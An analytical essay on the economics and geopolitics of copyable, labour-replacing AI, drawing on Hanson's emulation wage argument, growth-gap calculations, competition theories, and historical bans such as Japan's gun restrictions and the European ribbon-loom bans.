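# Can a country that permits labour-replacing AI be pressured to forgo it?

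## What is emulation-like AI, and who would lose from it?

Emulation-like AI is any AI that can replace a human worker in most jobs and that its owner can copy at low cost, whether or not it derives from a human brain. Brain emulation is one route to it. A brain emulation (also called an "em" or "upload") is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but AI trained on data, rather than modelled on a particular brain, already does part of the work in many occupations.

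In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that copyable workers would raise total wealth but cut the market value of human labour. This creates a political problem between countries, because a country that allows the software can expect to grow richer while people inside and outside its borders lose much of their earning power. Other governments can copy that country, tolerate it, ask for compensation or try to stop it, and their choice depends a good deal on who loses and how much.

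### Why copying matters more than origin

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches the outputs by other means a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or retrieve nothing.

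A client who needs a contract has little reason to care about this difference, so long as the contract is sound. Wages depend on the cost of producing each additional lawyer. Every human lawyer needs an upbringing, schooling and years of practice, so the next one costs about as much as the last. With software, somebody pays for the training once, and each further worker costs only hardware, power and upkeep. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an employer who trains one emulation for a job and then makes a million copies of it. An emulation that nobody could copy would add only one worker to the labour force.

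For the same reason, it is natural to treat emulation as one member of a larger family. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes it as a kind of AI that is likely to arrive this century, unless other forms of AI arrive first and change the course of events.

An AI's origin does matter in two ways. A brain emulation has its own preferences, so in Hanson's story the em has to agree to be copied. A trained AI is usually assumed to have no say, so its agreement isn't needed and the lowest price for its work is the cost of running it. Its earnings also go to its owner, whereas Hanson's ems collect wages and pay off debts. Both differences make things worse for human wage earners and better for the owners.

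### Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be harder than copying it. He compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know its language well. On Hanson's assumption, human skills would still command high wages when the first uploads appeared, so copying those skills would be profitable.

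He starts with an upload who is a contract lawyer and is indifferent to whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy gets none of these. She might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, have to cover some minimum standard of living.

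Hanson next removes the generous patron from the example. If wages are well above the minimum, a lender can advance the price of the new hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings and still prefer to exist. Hanson then reintroduces the lawyer's feelings. She may like the company and dislike the competition, and the balance between these feelings determines the minimum expected income at which she will make another copy.

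As long as contract lawyers earn more than this threshold, another copy is worth making. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes their pay down, until pay reaches the threshold and the copying stops. Even if most uploads refuse to take part, a few willing ones are enough to produce this result, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Pay settles near the lowest wage any of them will accept. The world then has more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs.

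The same happens in other trades, because copies will borrow to learn any work that pays more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning it. In the book, Hanson roughly estimates that by the time competing ems derive from about 1,000 scanned people, and about as many useful tweaks to their minds exist, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities.

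Several frictions could slow this down, and Hanson lists most of them. He expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads with poor bodies would do badly at physical work. A large family of copies thinks alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. Employers also need time to absorb new workers. Sellers might charge well above the cost of a copy to recover the cost of training, as software firms do, and a family of copies might centralise its decisions to control prices. This pricing power probably deserves more weight than he gave it. If only a handful of firms can train the best systems, they may keep prices above the cost of a copy for a long time, and the gain would then go to those firms rather than to their customers.

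Total wealth should rise even as wages fall, because lenders finance a copy only if they expect its output to cover its costs, so each new copy adds more than it uses up. Hanson counts as wealth the market value of all capital: land, company shares, and the earning capacity of uploads and humans. He expects ordinary people's earning capacity to lose value, but other capital to gain more than enough to offset the loss. He says only that this *can* make each person better off. Ordinary people would need to own shares in the firms that lend to uploads, enough of the uploads' wages would have to go into repaying those loans, and people would need to have diversified their savings beforehand. He doubts that everyone would diversify. Tax rules already encourage households to put much of their wealth into one house, and people who fail to diversify may later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

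### A wage earner and a shareholder

In a hypothetical country, there are 100 wage earners, who own nothing, and 100 shareholders, who do no paid work and own all the land, buildings and machines in equal shares. Output rises with the square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the workforce doubles output, and 100 workers produce $10 million a year. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Wage earners therefore receive half of the total and shareholders the other half, or $50,000 a year per person in each group.

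Now the country permits copies that cost $10,000 a year each, including hardware loans. Firms keep adding copies until one more would add only $10,000 to output, which happens at 2,500 workers. The workforce is then 25 times as large as before, and output is five times as large.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 humans | 100 humans and 2,400 copies |
| Output per year | $10 million | $50 million |
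| Cost of running the copies | none | $24 million |
| Left over for people | $10 million | $26 million |
| Income of each wage earner | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Income of each shareholder | $50,000 | $250,000 |

The shareholder gains $200,000 and the wage earner loses $40,000. Transferring one fifth of the gain would leave nobody worse off, but no market force would make that happen. Hanson advised politicians who felt they had to act to tax uploads and copies to fund such a transfer, rather than forbid them. A wage earner who also received $10,000 a year in dividends before the change would break even, with a total income of $60,000, which is why Hanson's advice to diversify makes sense.

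In this model, pay stays at $10,000 even if the shareholders reinvest and the stock of machines grows, because any rise above that figure leads to more copies. The real world would be more complicated, and people would keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Still, the example shows how average income can more than double while half the population loses four fifths of its earnings.

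The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed Hanson's book for Econlib in 2016, objected to its description of humans as "marginalized" in an em economy. He wrote that people who own the capital would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge, and that the robots would dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders today. He is right about the people in the lower right-hand corner of the table, but his point doesn't help anyone in the row above. Caplan also worried that the owners could be expropriated. Fast ems might live through so many generations in one human year that a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriation in each generation would add up to about 40 per cent a year. He thought the danger remote because he expected employers to choose docile people to copy, but even shareholders' gains would depend on someone upholding their property rights.

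### Workers at home, workers abroad, and rival states

From here on, "losers" means people or countries that a technology leaves worse off after any compensation they actually receive. The wage earner in the example is a loser until the shareholder pays compensation, even if the shareholder could easily afford it.

Workers in the permitting country are the obvious losers. Their one advantage is that the government that allowed the copies can also tax the profits from them, and in a democracy has to face these workers at elections.

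Workers abroad who compete with that country's exports have no such hold. A contract drafted by a copy can be sent abroad as a file, so lawyers who sell into the same market will see their fees fall towards the cost of running the copy. This will happen even if their own country bans copies, unless it also blocks imports of their work. People in their country who buy contracts gain from the lower price, but the profits arise in another jurisdiction, where these lawyers have no vote and their own government has little power to tax. People whose work must be done in person are affected later, for the reason Hanson gave about janitors.

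States can lose as well, because their relative power can fall even when every citizen is better off in absolute terms. The size of the loss depends on how fast the permitting country would grow, and estimates of that differ widely. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks. Doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year, too fast for any rival to respond in the usual way, by building up its own strength over a decade. Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim" and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Suppose he is right about the ceiling, and growth in the permitting country rises from 3 to 6 per cent. After ten years its economy would be about a third larger, relative to its rivals, than it would otherwise have been, a shift of a size that governments have lived with before.

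In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications of uploads beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. He treated upload soldiers as one more case of cheap labour, with no clear effect on whether attack or defence has the advantage. This seems to dismiss the issue too quickly, because armies draw on national output. A government with a large and lasting lead in growth can turn it into a military lead if it chooses.

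These losers would want different things. Money can compensate workers for lost wages, at home or abroad, if someone pays it. A government that fears for its security will want either a share in the technology or for its neighbour to stop using it, and a payment will reassure that government only to the extent that it narrows the gap in strength between the two countries.

### Permitting, restricting and forgoing

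A permitting country is one whose law allows firms to build emulation-like AI and put it to work at scale. Permission comes in degrees. Caplan points out that even the most favourable political environments have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten those in power, and even zoning could hold up an em economy. A restricting country bans, caps or delays emulation-like AI within its borders. It might allow research but forbid commercial use, or license a fixed number of copies.

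A country forgoes the technology only if it gives up something within its reach, so a poor country without chips or engineers forgoes nothing by passing a ban. A country with both may forgo the technology by choice or under pressure. Pressure here means threats or inducements, from trade penalties to force, meant to make another country give something up. Whether other governments apply pressure depends on their tolerance for losers, which is how much uncompensated loss, at home or abroad, they accept before they act against the technology that causes it.

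A few more terms recur later. Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places that still allow it. It underlies Hanson's claim that a ban without world government or strong multilateral agreements would only delay uploads. Regulatory convergence is the opposite tendency, in which many countries adopt similar restrictions even though no treaty or threat compels them. A commitment problem arises when a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. A state that sees no deal it can trust may take preventive action, which means using force, sabotage or the denial of inputs to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

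### Where the technology stands in 2026

Emulating a brain requires recordings of its neurons' activity, a map of their connections, and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Mapping has progressed faster than recording. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners.

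A map of a fly's brain is far from an emulation of an office worker, and even the fly results need careful interpretation. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body and obtained several behaviours (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also steer a digital fly's body (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured how the animal's brain works.

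Max Schons, the physician who led the work on the State of Brain Emulation report, gives the fullest public estimate of date and cost in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. If researchers first succeed with an animal of under a million neurons, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. He says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later, possibly as late as the end of the century. He doubts that AI will shorten the wait by much, because the slow steps involve physically handling tissue.

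Two details in Schons's essay bear on Hanson's economics. First, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Generic emulations would lack professional training such as a law degree, whereas Hanson's copies threaten wages because they start work already trained. Second, Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons needs about 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run today's AI, and would still be slowed by moving data between them. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, that is $40,000 an hour. In the example above, assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the worker starts on $25 an hour and the copy costs $5 an hour. The cost of an emulation would have to fall 1,600-fold before copies began to push that wage down, and 8,000-fold to push the wage down to the level in the table.

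Trained AI is much further along than brain emulation and much cheaper to run, so any emulation-like AI that governments face soon is more likely to come from it. It already does much of the work of programming, which Hanson expected to be automated early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Some other part of the job, presumably one that people do, still limits how much software is released.

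The employment figures are consistent with this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This does not prove that AI caused the gap, since exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. But it is roughly what one would expect early on, because firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. Hanson's wage collapse requires software that does the whole job, whereas software that does half of it may raise the pay of the person who does the rest.

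Suppose a country has software that can do a worker's whole job, and permits its use. The country's shareholders grow rich, lawyers and programmers elsewhere see their fees fall, and rival governments notice the country's growth. Those governments have a reason to permit the software too, so that their own citizens own some of the copies, but they also have a reason to want the first country to stop. Does one country's permission lead the others to follow it or to intervene?

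## Why might one permitting country defeat everyone else's ban?

Hanson expected many people to want uploads banned. Voters already get upset about foreign workers competing for their jobs, and he thought "machine-people" with strange values would upset them more. But he thought bans would only delay uploads, because without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would develop them anyway. Even under a world government, people might copy uploads in secret, perhaps using cryptography.

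He also thought that delay would do harm, because computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban. Uploads would then be cheap to copy and fast to run from the start. Copies of a few early uploads could fill most of the jobs before anyone else caught up, and the sudden change would add to the risk of military and social instability.

The chance that at least one country will permit the technology depends partly on how many can build it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 20 countries can build emulation-like AI, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a ban. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep it is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. With only five capable countries, the chance is 77 per cent. But governments don't decide independently, and their tendency to adopt similar regulations is the main evidence against Hanson's claim.

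Even if he is right, the other 19 countries could keep their bans while the permitting country gets rich. The bans will fail only if that country pulls well ahead, its wealth gives it some power over the others (or makes them fear that it will), and this happens before they find another solution.

### Competition and choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. According to this theory, economic and military competition confine technology, and the institutions that develop around it, to a narrow set of paths. A society that tries a different path risks losing markets, wars or influence to societies that don't. If that happens, it either changes course or becomes much less important.

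How much room the theory leaves for choice depends mainly on the scale considered. In a single country over a single decade, who governs and which unions and firms influence them matter a great deal. Across many countries and a century or more, these differences tend to matter little. A ban on emulation-like AI could therefore be popular, well enforced and successful for 20 years, and still be a losing policy over 100. Dafoe regards his theory as a special case of a broader one, in which practices spread because something selects for them. That selection can come from war or trade, but it may also come from fashion or conviction.

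Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, applies a similar mechanism to Marx's theory of history. Countries and cultures compete economically and fight each other, and those with more advanced technology are more likely to survive. A less technologically advanced state may still survive because of mountains, allies or luck.

The rise of farming is the standard example of a change that spread through competition even though few people would have chosen it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi writes that farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary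 future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not that world is bad.

Permitting copyable workers is fairly similar to adopting farming, which made the group stronger while its typical member ate worse. In the example of the wage earner and the shareholder, permitting copies made the country richer but half of its people poorer. If competition selects for the strength of the whole country, that half's losses count against the policy only to the extent that they weaken the country, for instance through strikes or unrest.

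### What could take the pressure off

Assadi names three conditions under which societies could escape this kind of pressure. One is a world government, which would have a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere and so could ban an advantageous practice without leaving anyone outside the ban to profit from it. No existing body comes close to that. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can offer countries help with civilian nuclear power and withhold it from those it believes are seeking weapons, but it has no force of its own.

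Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States have occasionally cooperated in a comparable way, as when they cut the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

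Assadi's remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a society ignore its competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may be an example. While farmers were taking over the continents, no one had ships good enough to reach the islands and compete with the islanders.

If competition is bound to prevail when all three conditions are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance of their all being absent:

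P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The product is a lower bound because the conditions only make a choice possible. A world government might still permit the practice, or it might collapse after a century. Assadi gives no estimates, so the probabilities here are invented: 90 per cent that there is no world government, 70 per cent that there is no strong coordination in that case, and 60 per cent that there is no defensive advantage if the other two are missing. The lower bound is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent.

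Assadi concludes that only someone with a specific set of highly confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility, but moderate confidence in each condition can be enough. Giving each condition a 63 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, lowers the bound to 5 per cent.

The formula also assumes that competition will prevail if there is no world government, treaty or moat to prevent it, which is open to doubt. If countries sometimes forgo a profitable technology without any of these protections, the formula needs a fourth factor for the probability that competition prevails. Setting that factor at 80 per cent lowers the result from 38 per cent to 30. The factor could well be lower for a single technology over a few decades, because Assadi is writing about the whole future of humanity, and a restriction that fails in the very long run can still last longer than the lifetimes of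 the people who voted for it.

### How quickly a gap opens

The time available to a restricting country depends on relative growth rates. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the permitting one grows at a rate *g* a year while the restricting one grows at *r*. The permitting economy is five times as large after

t = ln 5 / ln[(1 + g) / (1 + r)] years.

The table below uses 3 per cent growth for the restricting country throughout. The last column is for a permitting country whose economy starts at one fifth the size of its rival's, and so has to grow 25-fold relative to it.

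| Growth of the permitting country | Time until it is five times as large, from equality | The same, from one fifth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 56 years | 112 years |
| 20% a year | 10.5 years | 21 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
| Doubles every month | 2.3 months | 4.7 months |

In the top row, where the permitting country's growth rate only doubles, a ban could last for two generations before the gap became overwhelming. At 20 per cent growth, the government that passed the ban might leave office before the gap caused trouble, but its successor would have to deal with it. In the bottom row, a legislature would barely have time to debate a response. A permitting country's small size would protect restricting countries less than one might hope. If it started with one hundredth of another country's output, it would draw level in 30 years at 20 per cent growth,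 and in seven if its output doubled every year.

An economy could plausibly grow by 20 per cent a year. Today, each extra machine adds less to output than the last unless there are also extra people to work with it. If investment can buy the workers as well as the machines, returns no longer have to diminish in this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country invests 40 per cent of its output, and each dollar invested in machines and AI copies yields 50 cents of output a year. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent a year. Assadi cites growth models in which full automation has this effect, with growth depending only on investment until the economy reaches physical limits. Output in the wage earner's country rose fivefold once and then stopped growing, because its land, buildings and machines stayed fixed. Land, energy and ore are harder to multiply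 than software, so the real outcome probably lies between these two cases.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain and, by Assadi's figures, raised the country's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. He suggests, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 per cent. That is too high if "similar" means outgrowing the rest of the world by as much as Britain did. Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same gain would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require a gain of over 100-fold. But even three quarters of the world's output would surely be enough to worry other countries.

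A gap this large depends on one country speeding up while the rest do not. Assadi points out that several might accelerate at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance among them roughly unchanged and put only the restricting countries behind. A restricting country could also change its mind. If it can buy or copy the software later and catch up quickly, it loses little by banning the technology early. The pressure to follow at once is greatest where a late start is hard to make up, for example because chips and power stations take years to build.

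### From a richer neighbour to a stronger one

North Korea has about one twentieth of South Korea's output. Assadi notes that it has far more than one twentieth of the South's political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. He thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output might hold considerable leverage over a coalition with the other 95 per cent. The more technology favours defence, the larger an economic lead must be, and the faster it must grow, to overwhelm a rival. But if a rich country learned to block nuclear missiles and its rivals could not, a modest economic lead might be enough.

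An economy five times the size does not yield five times the military budget. In the wage earner's country, nearly half of that output was spent on running the AI copies, so the amount left for people to spend or the government to tax rose only 2.6-fold. But the government could use cheap copies to design weapons, so the same budget might buy more than before.

A restricting country with nuclear weapons could therefore probably keep its ban for as long as it liked, but the ban may protect fewer workers every year. Nuclear deterrence does not bring back foreign clients who have left the country's lawyers, or stop investors from moving their savings to where returns are higher. Voters may repeal the ban without any foreign pressure. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally also risk coercion by a much richer neighbour.

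### Selection and foresight

Farming took thousands of years to displace hunting and gathering, whereas a dispute over AI might last a few decades. States rarely cease to exist because of bad economic policy in that time. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He thinks these countries would be more competitive if they relaxed the rules, but no rival has conquered them for keeping the rules in place.

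He offers two reasons why selection may be weak at present. Most people in modern societies live far above subsistence, so they can keep up practices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes conditions too quickly for any set of institutions to prove successful. Selection could become stronger if growth and invention eventually slow.

Hanson made a related point about human values in 1994. He thought selection for large families was too slow to catch up with a changing world, but that uploads would change this because factories could make them as fast as people could pay for them. The same may apply to countries. If a permitting country can multiply its workforce within a year, policy differences that once took centuries to matter could matter within one government's term.

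Foresight works faster than selection, because a government that sees defeat coming can act before it happens. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Other rulers have clearly reasoned the same way, but a few quotations can't show how common such reasoning is or how much it changes policy.

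### A test on two centuries of technology

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for the effect in data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

One model of technology adoption starts from the premise that most countries import nearly all their technology and that somebody at home usually resists it. By one estimate, lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how fast technologies spread. In the model, some groups reward the government for blocking a technology, while others reward it for supporting one. The government also knows that it may get into a dispute with another country. If the two countries are close in strength, both escalate and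 either may win. If one is much stronger, the other backs down.

Technology makes a country stronger, and the extra strength is worth most when its possible opponents are about as strong as it is. Suppose each opponent's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. A country that gains 0.1 then overtakes 5 per cent of them. If the range is only −0.5 to +0.5, the same gain takes it past 10 per cent. Milner and Solstad therefore predicted that governments would support new technology more when power is spread evenly among states.

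To measure how evenly power was spread, they averaged each state's shares of world population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. From these averages they calculated an index that would be 0 if all states were equal and 1 if one state held everything. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. For each technology they measured the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway per person, and dropped the technology once its use in the leading country began to decline.

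Across more than 82,000 observations, adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. When the index of concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in the use of a technology rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. At the higher rate, the number of units per person would about triple over 20 years, instead of growing to about 2.3 times its starting level. The effect was larger than that of a comparable change in a country's level of democracy, and it grew by about 20 per cent when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. Past changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but past changes in adoption did not help to predict later changes in concentration.

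One historical example is the Swedish railway. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding, and opponents warned that railways would spread cholera. The Crimean War began in October 1853, and the order that had kept peace among the great powers collapsed. Parliament soon voted for large public investment in railways, which Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railway construction.

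The statistical evidence is weaker than its 82,000 observations suggest. The concentration index has only one value for each year, so the data contain fewer than 200 values of it, and those from neighbouring years are similar. Its apparent effect could also reflect anything else that changed worldwide over the same period. When Milner and Solstad averaged everything by year, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in adoption, but its estimated effect shrank by about a third once they controlled for the spread of democracy. They acknowledge that it is hard to separate a state's power from its use of technology, since the power index includes steel and energy.

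Even at face value, an extra 1.3 percentage points a year is pressure that a country could resist. None of the 20 technologies could replace workers in most jobs, so none gave as many people a reason to resist as labour-replacing AI would. Milner and Solstad also warn that their theory may fit less well for frontier technology, such as the machines that make computer chips, because a few leading states may be able to keep it to themselves.

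Their result complicates the competition argument. If the permitting country pulls far ahead, power becomes more concentrated, and on their estimates adoption elsewhere should slow down. In the model, a state that is far weaker will back down in a dispute with or without a little more technology, so its government might as well listen to the lobbies at home. Rivalry should therefore put most pressure on a ban while the lead is still small enough to close. At 20 per cent growth, that period might last about a decade. Afterwards the leading country may be strong enough to end the ban, but it may not care about doing so.

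### Japan and the gun

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known case of a country that seems to have given up a powerful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in the 1540s, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades the armies of the civil wars were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country in the early 1600s, they required a licence to make guns, and production dwindled. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented this as a deliberate return to the sword, and as proof that a society can give up a technology it has mastered.

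Historians have doubted the story. Feudal lords kept guns in their armouries throughout the period. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them against the animals that ate their crops. Japan kept its guns but had stopped fighting wars, so the lords had little reason to buy more or improve the ones they had.

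On this reading, the shogunate did within Japan what Assadi expects a world government to do, by ending the contest that had made guns worth having. The sea and the distance from Europe also gave the country a strong defensive advantage. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising cases of technological divergence among premodern societies, argues that they should make us think more paths are open than we would naively assume, although it raises the question of how far such cases bear on the modern era. Japan's case suggests that a society can follow a different path for a very long time when nobody can punish it for doing so.

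Both protections failed at about the same time. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports, and the lords and the shogun began buying modern weapons, partly to use against each other. The shogunate fell in 1868 after more than 250 years. For most of that time, the countries that might have threatened it were pulling ahead only slowly. An economy that gains 1 per cent a year on its rival takes about 160 years to become five times as large as that rival, while the permitting country in the second row of the table takes ten and a half years.

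## What happened when governments banned labour-saving machines?

Bans on labour-saving machines are a closer parallel to a ban on emulation-like AI than Japan's restrictions on guns, which kept the peace among its lords but did little to protect jobs. Each of these machines, however, took over only one trade. Governments in the ribbon-weaving towns of central Europe and in a silk district of southern China sided with the workers and shut the machines down, while Britain's government sided with the owners and sent troops against workers who broke machines.

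### The ribbon loom

In the 17th and 18th centuries, several European governments restricted or banned the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once where an ordinary loom wove one. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx repeats hearsay that Danzig's council had the inventor of an early version secretly killed because it feared the loom would turn weavers into beggars. He also lists a series of bans. Riots by ribbon weavers forced Leiden's council to act against the loom in the 1620s, and the Dutch States General restricted it several times before permitting it, with conditions, in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. Emperor Leopold I banned it throughout the Holy Roman Empire in 1685, and Charles VI renewed that ban in 1719. Hamburg's senate ordered the public burning of a loom.

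The pressure for these bans came mainly from ribbon weavers and their guilds, which were associations of masters that controlled who could practise a trade in their town. For 300 to 600 years from the thirteenth century, anyone who wanted to practise industry or commerce in most European towns needed a licence from the relevant guild (Ogilvie, 2014, *The Economics of Guilds*). Guilds could therefore help enforce the bans by refusing to employ a journeyman who had worked on a forbidden loom.

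To protect weavers in Augsburg or Cologne, a ban also had to keep out ribbons woven on the loom elsewhere. The imperial ban seems to have covered trade in such ribbons, much as the 1906 treaty against white phosphorus matches covered imports as well as manufacture. But the emperor had few ways of enforcing it. Imperial laws of 1676, 1689 and 1702 against most French imports failed because a number of territories, especially the trading cities, ignored them. *Imperial Trade Ordinance*, in German History in Documents and Images, reports that the imperial bodies also could not enforce the emperor's 1731 ordinance on the crafts and left the job to the territorial states, which were cautious about confronting the guilds.

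Basel, outside the Empire, was free to use the loom. Refugees from the Netherlands and France had started its silk-ribbon industry in the early seventeenth century. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, the city's weavers gained an advantage over their French competitors only when they reconstructed a Dutch loom around 1670. By the 1780s, cottage weavers in the countryside were working more than 2,000 of these looms. Basel's own guild masters had complained about the loom too, but the merchants who profited from it had strong influence on the city council.

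Basel's looms were running about 15 years before the imperial ban, so the ban did not drive them there. To the extent that anyone enforced it, the ban stopped weavers inside the Empire from competing on equal terms and left the trade's growth to weavers elsewhere. This kind of leakage is slower than a factory relocating.

It is hard to tell whether Cologne lost its lead in the German silk industry to Krefeld because it banned the loom in 1676. The timing fits, since *Manufacturing Silk*, in German History in Documents and Images, dates the loss to the late seventeenth century. But Krefeld's leading silk makers were Mennonites who had left less tolerant territories because of their religion, and they might have overtaken Cologne anyway. The wider move of industry out of the towns is also hard to attribute to bans. Ogilvie describes craft guilds weakening after 1500 as trade and industry moved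 to the countryside, where employers would have found cheap labour even if guilds had allowed every machine.

The bans ended territory by territory. In July 1749 the ministers of Frederick II of Prussia issued *Edict, Daß sämtlichen*, which allowed ribbon makers in all his lands to set up ribbon mills of the kind common in Switzerland, alongside their ordinary looms. Journeymen and apprentices who worked on the mills were to keep their standing in the guild, which suggests that guilds had been punishing them. The mention of Switzerland also suggests that the ministers knew the Swiss were ahead in using the mills.

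Marx dates open permission to use the ribbon mill in Electoral Saxony to 1765. A file from that year in the Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt, *Aufhebung des Verbots über Nutzung der Band- und Schnurmühlen*, may well concern the same measure. Its title mentions both the end of a ban on ribbon and cord mills and a new ban on buying foreign goods for use at home. If the file does concern that measure, the government still wanted to protect its weavers, but now did so by keeping out foreign goods and letting the weavers use the better machine.

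### Competition between towns

In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente model how competition between towns affects guilds. Skilled craftsmen in each town can organise to block a machine that would reduce their earnings. A bigger market isn't enough to overcome their resistance, because it also gives them more to defend. They stop resisting when towns compete so closely that they would gain more than they lose by adopting the machine. Desmet and colleagues use this to explain why England, where towns competed more closely, industrialised long before China.

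A simple calculation shows why close competitors matter. Suppose a loom lets one weaver do the work of four, and the price of ribbon falls to a quarter. If the town's sales only double, it needs half as many weavers as before. If sales rise eightfold, it needs twice as many. In general, a *k*-fold rise in productivity, passed on fully in lower prices, multiplies employment by

k^(e − 1),

where *e* is the elasticity of demand, or roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. The two outcomes correspond to elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5. A remote town sells mostly to people who already buy its ribbons, so its elasticity is low. A town with many competitors nearby can take their customers by cutting its price, so its elasticity is high.

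This works best for the towns that adopt first. Once every town has the loom, none can undersell the others, and the number of weavers depends on how many more ribbons people want in total. Each guild may therefore have good reason to accept the loom even though weavers as a whole would be better off if nobody had it.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1998) that people who lose from a useful technology can rarely defeat it in the market, so they turn to regulation, the courts or violence. A ruler who controls the whole market can give them what they want. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr stresses that Europe was divided among many rulers, so an inventor turned away by one could try another. The ribbon loom's history fits this well, since the emperor could ban the loom, but not in Basel.

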